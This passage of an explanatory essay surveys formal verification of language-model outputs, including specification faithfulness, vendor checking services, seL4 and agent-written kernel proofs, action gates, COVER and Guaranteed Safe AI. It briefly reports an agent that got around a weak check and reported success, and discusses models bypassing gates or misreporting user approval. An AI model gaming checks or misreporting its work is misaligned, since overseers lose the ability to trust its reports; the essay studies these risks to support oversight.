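The researchers' own system, VCG, requires a postcondition that refers to the specification. On one set of Rust problems, 124 of its 1,080 fully verified programs (11%) still failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (15%) on another set. Faulty specifications are a likely cause, but Vempaty and colleagues note that errors in the translation into Rust or in the tests could also explain the failures.

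For the second set, they also checked the specifications more directly by turning each postcondition into a program and testing whether it accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. Of 1,316 verified programs that had passed the hidden tests, 535 passed both this check and a comparison of preconditions. That is 41% of those programs and 7.8% of all attempts on this set. A working program with a valid proof can therefore still have a poor specification. Newer models have overtaken the one used in the experiment, so current success rates may be higher.

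### Hearsay, scientific methods and clinical trials

In law and medicine, the rules may already exist, and the hard part is deciding whether a description meets their conditions. In *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026), experts write the rules and describe each condition in ordinary words. A language model finds the relevant people, statements or methods in a text and decides which conditions they meet, and a reasoner then applies the rules.

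One of their three tasks is to identify hearsay, which in American evidence law is a statement made outside court that someone offers as evidence that what it asserts is true. Suppose Arthur told Bill, in English, that he thought Mary had robbed a bank. This isn't hearsay if a lawyer offers it to prove that Arthur knew English, rather than that Mary robbed the bank. The rule is simple, but the model has to understand why the lawyer is using the statement. The other tasks are to decide whether a scientific text applies a method to a problem and whether a claim about who can join a clinical trial follows from the trial's criteria.

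Sadowski and Chudziak tested eleven models on 94 examples of each task. The average F1 score was 79.8% with the reasoner and 75.2% when the models answered directly after seeing a few solved examples. When the models judged the same conditions but also drew the conclusion themselves, the score fell to 70.1%.

The system found more of the true cases than direct answers did (85% compared with 69%), but its positive verdicts were less often right (79% compared with 85%). The reasoner applied its rules consistently, but it couldn't correct for the model misjudging the conditions.

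The reasoner also contributed less than the scores suggest. Its largest advantage was on clinical trials, where the average score was about 20 points higher than when the models drew the conclusion themselves. But the decisive condition in that task is whether the claim follows from the criteria, which is the whole question, so the reasoner only repeated the model's answer. The advantage presumably came from not letting the model change that answer afterward. On hearsay, where the rule has several separate conditions, the advantage was less than one point.

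The method also needs rules that determine the answer. Sadowski and Chudziak tested it on diagnosing respiratory infections, where the same symptoms can fit several illnesses. The method's F1 score was 14.5%, compared with 97.9% for direct answers. So a narrow domain can be a poor candidate for formal rules even when it has many written criteria.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that checks a language model's answers against a customer's rules, such as a company's refund policy. *VERAFI* (2025), a paper on a financial assistant, describes how the service works. A language model translates the rules into SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, and keeps a plain-language version next to each formula.

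AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) states that the service delivers "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This is the vendor's claim, not an independent result, and "up to" suggests the best case. The figure also doesn't make clear how often the service approves a wrong answer, since a checker that approved everything would detect 100% of correct responses. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99% figure.

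Customers don't have to write the formulas themselves. AWS says the service can process documents of up to about 100 pages at once. Customers still have to test the resulting policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announced a feature that generates test questions to help them. If an answer is wrong, the customer has to find out whether the fault is in the original document, its translation into rules, or the translation of the question.

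### Checking the translation

A checker can't prove that a formal statement means what the user meant, because it would need a second formal statement of that meaning, and somebody would have to check that one too. Developers therefore look for signs of a bad translation.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) translates instructions for an AI agent into formal rules and checks them in two ways. A parser rejects rules that have syntax errors, contradict each other or have no effect. A language model then checks whether the rules match the original instructions. Only the parser's checks are exact, and a rule that allows payments up to $10,000 instead of $1,000 could pass them. The system would then depend on the language model to catch the error.

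*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* uses correct and corrupted outputs to test specifications that models wrote for all 164 HumanEval problems in the language of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The problems had an average of 756 correct outputs and ten corrupted ones each, and a language model had to find the proofs.

One problem is to sort only the items at every third position. Its specification has three conditions: the output contains the same items as the input, the items at every third position are in order, and all other items stay where they were. Without the last condition, a program that sorts the whole list would pass. Checking the specification against a wrong output in which the other items have moved would expose the omission, because the specification would accept that output.

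The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed the whole test on 28% of the problems, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, on 1.2%. But specifications written and reviewed by human experts passed the correct-output part of the test on only 30% of the problems. The system's ability to find proofs therefore limited the scores, so a failure doesn't show that a specification was wrong. The clearest weakness was syntax, since 36 of Gemini's 164 specifications weren't valid Rocq. All 46 that passed the correct-output part also passed the wrong-output part, though that part used only ten wrong outputs and a language model did some of the checking.

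These models date from 2025 or earlier, and EasyProver's results suggest that newer ones would find many more of the proofs. The scores are weak evidence of how often a current model translates faithfully.

Yin (2026) argues in *Grading the Graders* that a guarantee should be judged by where its specification comes from, and proposes six levels. At level 0, a language model decides what to check. Level 1 uses fixed rules derived from the text of the problem, and level 2 uses independent evidence, such as a known answer or a measurement. Level 3 uses a formal system that can settle one property, and level 4 uses one that can settle a whole domain. Level 5 would be a guarantee for any property, which is impossible.

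If a model writes a theorem and Lean checks the proof, the proof is at level 4 but the theorem's statement is still at level 0. Adding a second language model doesn't raise that level, because it may make the same mistakes as the first. For the tax question, rules from tax lawyers would have a better basis than rules written by a model, but the facts the model took from the conversation would still be at level 0.

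Yin also distinguishes checking a proposed answer from showing that no answer is missing. If a model gives 3 as the solution to x² = 9, substituting 3 into the equation confirms that answer but doesn't show that −3 is also a solution.

The scale helps show what a claim of verification depends on, but it doesn't measure reliability. A model that translates faithfully 99% of the time gets the same level as one that does so 60% of the time. The paper is mainly conceptual, and is a preprint by a single author, who classified 11 of the 17 systems in its survey from their abstracts.

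### Sound guarantees and false assurances

An invented example shows how these limits combine. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests, and its model can translate 300 of them into formal statements. The checker proves 80% of these, or 240. If 90% of the proved statements are faithful, 216 users get a sound guarantee. The other 24 get a valid proof of something they didn't ask about, which gives them false assurance. The remaining 760 answers have no proof, because the model couldn't formalise 700 requests and the checker couldn't prove 60 statements.

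We can change one number at a time:

| Change | Sound guarantees | False assurances | No proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 216 | 24 | 760 |
| The checker proves every formal statement | 270 | 30 | 700 |
| The model can formalise 60% of requests | 432 | 48 | 520 |
| 99% of proved statements are faithful | about 238 | about 2 | 760 |

A better prover or a broader translator increases the number of both sound guarantees and false assurances. Only more faithful translation reduces the number of false assurances. EasyProver's success in Lean therefore doesn't settle whether a broad assistant could offer trustworthy proofs.

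A proof can give false assurance even when the answer is correct. For example, the model may use the wrong limit for a gain so small that none of it is taxable under either limit. The user would still have no good reason to rely on the proof, and the mistake might matter for the next question.

The share of faithful statements may also differ between the full set and those that are proved. Suppose 270 of the 300 formal statements are faithful and the checker proves 216 of them. If the other 30 are all too weak, like the specification that an empty list always satisfied, the checker may prove all 30. Then 30 of the 246 proofs, or 12%, would give false assurance, although only 10% of the translations were unfaithful. Unfaithful translations can also be false statements, which a sound checker can't prove, so requiring a proof would filter those out.

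### Whether the labour problem has gone

Project Halo and Cyc needed people to write every rule by hand. The strongest evidence that language models have changed this comes from proofs. The proof about part of the Catala compiler took one person-month. EasyProver settles most tasks in several benchmarks without human help, and its developers produced 11,533 candidate specifications for their Rust programs without paying experts to write them.

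Models can also draft rules. Beg and colleagues describe Req2Spec, a language-processing tool that correctly formalised 71% of 222 car-software requirements at Bosch. They also describe SpecGen, which used a language model to produce verifiable specifications for 279 of 384 programs. In their survey, short statements about one point in a program were more reliable than full contracts. Most of the systems they cover are older than current models, so these rates probably understate what is now possible.

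However, automatically generated specifications aren't necessarily the right ones. When EasyProver proves one of the 11,533 candidates, the program has that property, but the property may not be what the programming problem asked for. Experts needed several person-weeks to write the 164 specifications for HumanEval, and even after reviewing each other's work, they didn't claim that every specification was correct. Sadowski and Chudziak's system also relies on experts to write the rules for each task.

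Some of the labour has therefore moved from writing rules to checking them. A hundred domains as complex as French family benefits would need about 150,000 lines. If a specialist could check one line a minute, one reading would take 2,500 hours, or a little over a person-year. A large company could afford that, but a single reading may miss many errors, as it did when law students checked the Catala version of section 121.

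Better tools could make this reading more reliable. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) studies access policies, the rules that determine who may use which data in a cloud service. The paper found that language models explained these policies fluently but couldn't reason precisely enough about their meaning. Its tool uses an exact method to work out which requests a policy allows, and a language model to simplify the description. In a user study, the tool raised people's accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93%. The result is promising, but an access policy only allows or refuses requests, so its effects are easier to describe than those of a tax code.

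The best test of the remaining labour would be to repeat Project Halo with a language model. One team would encode a textbook chapter by hand while another corrected a model's draft, and both rule bases would be tested on the same new exam questions. Comparing the teams' hours and the rule bases' errors would show how much work the model had saved, but nobody seems to have run this test.

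## Choosing which parts of a system to verify

If people still have to check the rules that a language model drafts, verifying everything a broad assistant does would take too much work. Developers therefore have to decide which parts are worth the effort of a proof.

### Four designs for one conversation

In a verified-core design, a language model handles the conversation and calls formally verified programs wherever a specification exists. The assistant might have one program for section 121, one for concentrations and one for sorting. The proof guarantees that the tax program returns the right amount for whatever facts it receives. The model can still respond on any topic, but the guarantee covers only the verified programs. If the model omits an earlier home sale, calls the wrong program or miscopies the result, the user gets a wrong answer even though the verified programs worked correctly.

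Floridi recommends a layered design of this kind, with a verified core, learned components around it, and fallbacks in between. In his example, a self-driving car combines a verified braking controller with a neural network that interprets camera images. The controller brakes correctly under the conditions the proof assumes, but it may not brake at all if the network misses a pedestrian. Floridi presents the design as a consequence of his trade-off between certainty and scope. The design makes sense even though his inequality is false, because the argument for it only requires that verification takes more work as scope grows.

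In a checked-output design, the model proposes an answer, such as a tax amount or a repaired function, and the assistant presents it as verified only if a checker accepts it. This can work for any request that the model can put into formal language, without a verified program for each domain. The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may not accurately translate the request, and a correct answer may go unverified because the model can't find a proof.

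A bound-action design lets the model write anything but restricts what it can do. Before the assistant makes a payment, overwrites a file or sends a letter, a gate checks the action against formal rules. This guarantees that no action breaks the rules, provided that the gate has accurate information and the model cannot bypass it. The model keeps its full breadth in conversation, but its words can still do harm. If it wrongly tells the user that no tax is due, the user may not pay, and the gate cannot prevent this because it only checks the assistant's actions. Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. For example, ten payments of $900 would all pass a rule that limits each payment to $1,000.

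A narrow system answers requests in one domain and abstains from all others. If it covers section 121, each answer follows from its rules and the user's facts, but it can't answer chemistry questions or write condolence notes. It can fail by not detecting that a request is outside its domain. The sale of the aunt's house falls under section 121, but a program written for unmarried sellers might apply the $250,000 limit to her without asking about her late husband. Users may also turn to an unverified chatbot when the system abstains.

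The designs give different guarantees for the five requests:

| Request | Verified core | Checked output | Bound actions | Narrow tax system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on the house sale | Correct for the facts received | Follows from the formal rules and facts | None for the answer | Correct for the facts received, or no answer |
| Salt concentration | Correct for the facts received | Follows from the equation and facts | None for the answer | No answer |
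| Sorting function | The library's function sorts correctly | The repaired function sorts correctly | No change to the file without approval | No answer |
| Condolence letter | None | None for the tone | Not sent without approval | No answer |
| Tax result in the letter | Figure correct when it leaves the core | Figure matches the tax result | Not sent without approval | No answer |

Developers can combine these designs, for example by calculating the tax in a verified core and putting a gate in front of payments.

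### What seL4 cost

The best-known verified core is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel controls a computer's memory and what each program may access, so a mistake in it can affect everything else on the machine. The paper *seL4* presents a proof that the kernel's C code always follows an abstract specification of its behaviour. This implies, among other things, that the kernel never crashes. The proof assumes that the compiler, assembly code and hardware are correct.

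The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was 200,000 lines long in the proof assistant Isabelle. The whole project, including design and programming, took about 25 person-years.

*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the proof alone took about 20 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is over five hours per verified line. Roughly nine of those person-years went into tools and research that later projects could reuse. Excluding them, the proof took about three hours per line.

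Heiser (2026), who helped create seL4, writes that its verification is still unrivalled in breadth and depth, and that security- and safety-critical systems use the kernel. But few other developers have followed its example. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that for most systems, bugs were expected to cost less than the proofs that would eliminate them, partly because users, not developers, bear the cost of bugs. He predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream.

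### Whether AI-written proofs lower the cost

Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model on seL4's proofs and tested it on 660 of the project's theorems that they had kept out of the training data. The model proved 51.67% of them. The best earlier result was 27.06%, on a different set of 340 theorems. Another system has since proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a third seL4 benchmark.

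These tests cover only part of the work, because people had already stated the theorems and the small model also received definitions and lemmas relevant to each proof. When the seL4 team first verified the kernel, about 80% of the effort in the first main stage went into establishing invariants that hold while the kernel runs. The tests measure how well a model can prove such statements, but not whether it could come up with them.

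Two 2026 projects gave AI agents much more of the work. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) used agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) used them to write and verify a small JavaScript engine that translates programs into machine code while they run.

| System | Verified code | Proof | Effort | Main guarantee |
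|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 7,500 lines of C | 200,000 lines | About 20 person-years | The C code follows its specification |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | About 1.6 million lines | 102 days, with AI agents | The kernel keeps its invariants, and certain commands produce only permitted output |
| SafeJIT | About 6,500 lines of C | 485,000 lines | Four weeks, one researcher with AI agents | The engine never crashes |

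If only the two authors worked on xv6, and both did so full time, the proof took about seven person-months. That is a small fraction of the effort for seL4, but the projects didn't prove the same thing. The xv6 theorem permits a system that never prints anything, and it doesn't rule out one process reading another's data. But it covers the compiled kernel on a detailed model of the processor, so users don't have to trust the compiler or the assembly code. The authors also did much of the design themselves, and their instructions to the agents totaled about three times the length of the paper.

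The guarantee for SafeJIT is narrower, since the theorem would still hold if the engine calculated 2 + 2 as 5. The xv6 proof is public, but Ebner hasn't released the SafeJIT proof, so outsiders can't check it yet.

The agents' proofs run to about 240 lines per line of code for xv6 and 75 for SafeJIT, compared with 27 for seL4. Their length matters less than it would in an ordinary document, because a proof checker verifies the proof and people only need to read the theorem and its assumptions. "Never crashes" is a short requirement that suits almost any program, whereas the tax code needs its own long specification.

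Agents also find it harder to finish a project than to prove most of it. *Vero* (2026) tests them on whole software repositories. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort roughly tripled the cost and increased the share of proved specifications from 65% to 87%, while the number of fully verified repositories grew by a factor of 13.5. For a verified core, full verification matters more than the share of proved specifications, because an error in one unproved function could compromise the rest.

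Software can still contain serious mistakes after its proof is finished. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that agents wrote and verified in Ada/SPARK, a programming language with its own proof tools. One encoder worked for only one set of parameters, and a key-derivation function contained a transposition but passed every proof obligation. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

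### Which rules a gate can enforce

A bound-action design needs rules that a program can check, but many real rules also require judgement. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. A gate that treats materiality as a simple check may approve any disclosure that mentions a conflict.

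Rhodes tested whether language models can identify which conditions are checkable. Four models from three companies labelled each of 832 conditions as checkable or as requiring judgement. The conditions came from six sources, including the EU's AI Act, guidance from the US brokerage regulator FINRA, and the rules of a credit agent already in use.

The models' labels matched almost perfectly on clear cases, where kappa was at least 0.92. Kappa is 1 when two labellers always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. On the regulatory texts, it was between 0.20 and 0.50. Of 231 conditions from the AI Act and FINRA, GPT-4o labelled 41 as checkable and Llama 3.1 labelled 145.

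Developers can't solve this by choosing the most cautious model, because the most cautious model on one set of rules may be the least cautious on another. GPT-4o labelled only 1% of the judgement conditions in the regulatory texts as checkable, but 71% of those in the credit agent's rules. A newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later did so for 92%. Labelling a judgement condition as checkable is especially harmful because the system then doesn't pass it on for judgement.

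Rhodes therefore proposes a method called COVER, which tests the checks. A model writes a check for each condition, and COVER accepts the check only if it uses records that the agent can't alter. The check's result must also depend on those records and stay the same when their wording changes. For example, one rule forbids the agent to mark a customer's consent as logged without explicit consent. The agent fills in the "consent logged" field, so a check that used this field would only confirm the agent's own claim.

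COVER accepted 20 of the credit agent's 73 conditions, and 17 of those (85%) were actually checkable. When Rhodes instead accepted every condition that all four models labeled checkable, 34 of 41 (83%) were. COVER was therefore barely more precise and accepted about half as many conditions. It also can't establish that a check covers the whole rule. One rule had three separate requirements, and its check covered only one.

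These are small numbers from one credit agent, and a language model helped assign some of the reference labels. Still, they are a good reason for people to decide in advance which rules a gate enforces. Those rules should rely on facts the model can't change, such as a bank's record of past payments.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A gate can check whether a payment goes to an approved recipient without predicting what happens next. Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple and co-authors proposed in 2024, is meant to cover the effects of an AI system's actions as well. Its world model describes mathematically how actions change the system's surroundings, and its specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)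 has funded work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme.

Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026), in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, tested a small system with the same three parts. In their main example, a robot has to visit three places on a grid in the right order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move works as intended with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. The specification requires the robot to reach each place with probability at least 0.8, and to avoid the obstacle on the way with probability at least 0.7.

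The process has four steps:

1. A language model writes a list of rules, such as "move closer to the next goal if you can't slip into the obstacle's path".
2. PRISM, a program for analysing random processes, calculates the worst-case probability of meeting each requirement under these rules.
3. If the list falls short, the language model receives a description of where it failed and revises it.
4. Before the robot enters a new map, the system checks a stored list on that map and uses it only if it passes.

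In one example, a stored list reached a probability of 0.793, below the required 0.8, so the system rejected it and generated a new list, which reached 0.822.

Lists written by Claude Haiku 5.5 passed on 91% of the random test maps, compared with 77% for the best alternative, a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, while generating a new one took 808 seconds. A list therefore has to work on several maps to justify the time spent generating it.

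The system abstains when it has no list that passes. In one test, it abstained on 13 of 36 Pac-Man games because it couldn't find a list that kept the risk of being caught low enough. For much longer games, none of the methods in the study produced a controller that passed. The researchers also wrote the vocabulary for the rules by hand for each kind of environment, which further limits the system's breadth.

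Arya and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only relative to the model of the environment. Suppose a robot has to make three moves in a row, and each works with a probability of 0.95 in the model. The robot then succeeds with a probability of 0.95³, or about 0.86, which meets a requirement of 0.8. If the real floor is more slippery and each move works with a probability of 0.9, the robot succeeds only about 73% of the time and fails the requirement, even though the proof is still valid for the model.

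This gap is a central objection to Guaranteed Safe AI. According to Floridi's summary, Dickson argued in 2024 that formal verification isn't feasible for modern, opaque AI models, and that safety guarantees are often achievable only in simplified simulations. The robot's grid is one such simulation.

One reply is that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. Designers could require the proof to hold for any per-move success probability between 0.85 and 0.95. The three-move plan would then fail the requirement, because its chance of success could be as low as 0.85³, or about 0.61, and the system would have to find a safer plan or abstain. The system could also monitor the real robot and stop it when it slips more often than the model allows. Both measures make the guarantee more realistic, but they also make the system abstain more often and don't help with dangers that the model leaves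 out.

How much of Dickson's objection remains depends on what the world model has to describe. The proof for xv6 uses a detailed model of a real processor, including interrupts and power failures, so useful guarantees are possible outside simplified worlds. But engineers build processors to follow a written standard, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich still found a mistake in the official model of the processor they used. No such standard exists for how a patient reacts to a medicine or how an aunt understands a letter, so a proof about either would rest on much less reliable assumptions.

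### Checking a document with rules and neural networks

Many documents contain both details that a program can compare exactly and sentences that it can't. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) describe HAIMEDA, a system they built for such documents. It helps a German expert write reports for courts and insurers on damaged medical devices.

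Before the language model writes anything, the system uses logical rules to check that there is enough information. In one example, it needs either the device's type, serial number and category, or the category, a description of the damage and the party involved. If neither set is complete, the system doesn't generate the text. After the model writes the text, the system uses pattern matching to compare dates, numbers and identifiers with the source. It checks free-form sentences using similarity measures, including one based on a neural network that represents their meaning as vectors.

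Sigloch and Benzmüller ran 100 tests of each component, with invented or missing content that they had introduced on purpose:

| Content | Method | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required inputs | Logical rules | Not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | Pattern matching | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases | Semantic rules | 76% | 90% |
| Statements | Similarity | 72% | 65% |

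The logical rules were perfect at the narrow task of finding missing inputs. Pattern matching missed 17% of invented details even though the comparison is exact, presumably because the program first has to recognise a detail in the text. Free statements were harder still. If a report contained three invented statements and the system had an independent 72% chance of detecting each, it would catch all three only about 37% of the time.

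The expert also wrote three reports with HAIMEDA and three without it. On average, the system reduced the total time by 30%. Writing took half as long, but the final review took twice as long, so the automatic checks didn't replace human reading. These times are only a rough indication because they come from one expert and six reports.

### Choosing for a payment, a dose and a letter

An assistant should abstain when a mistake would be expensive and a refusal would be cheap. Let p be the probability that an answer or action is wrong, H the harm if it is, and A the cost of abstaining. On average, going ahead is better if

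p × H < A, or equivalently p < A/H.

A developer can lower p with a proof, but only if a specification exists. The proof is worth its cost if

N × (p₀ − p₁) × H > V,

where N is the number of requests before the rules change, and p₀ and p₁ are the error probabilities without and with verification. V is the cost of writing the specification, checking it and proving that the system meets it. AI-written proofs reduce V, while frequent changes to the rules reduce N.

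Small changes can take a lot of work to verify. When seL4's developers added a feature that changed less than 5% of the code, they needed about one person-year to repair the proof, or 17% of the original effort. AI agents could probably do such repairs much faster today, but people would still have to check that the new specification was right.

Suppose the user owes $4,500 in tax and asks the assistant to pay it. If a wrong payment loses the whole amount and asking for confirmation takes 50 cents' worth of the user's time, the assistant should pay without asking only if it makes fewer than one mistake in 9,000 payments. A bound-action design with a verified gate suits this task because confirmation is quick and the rule is easy to specify and rarely changes: the amount and recipient must match what the user approved, and the payment must happen only once. The approval should come directly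 from the user's banking app, because the language model might misreport what the user said in the conversation. The gate can't check whether $4,500 is the right amount of tax, so a verified core should calculate it.

Suppose a child needs 10 milligrams of a medicine per kilogram of body weight, up to a maximum of 500 milligrams. A child who weighs 18 kilograms, or about 40 pounds, should get 180 milligrams. If a parent enters the weight as 40 pounds and the program reads it as 40 kilograms, it recommends 400 milligrams. That is more than twice the right dose but below the maximum, and a proof that the arithmetic is correct wouldn't prevent the mistake.

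A narrow system fits best here. It should take the weight and its unit from a medical record or a connected scale, and the system should abstain if its dosing table is out of date or the weight is implausible for the child's age. Formal rules may not suit the choice of medicine, as Sadowski and Chudziak's test on respiratory infections suggests. Abstaining can harm the patient by delaying treatment, so when the system abstains, it should pass the question to a clinician who can answer in time.

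The condolence letter has no specification, and refusing to write it would protect nobody. The model can write it freely as long as a gate prevents the assistant from sending it before the user approves the text. The user can judge whether the letter sounds kind, but probably doesn't know the tax rules for surviving spouses. The assistant should therefore check any tax advice for the aunt against the verified core, or mention only the user's own result and say that her situation may differ.
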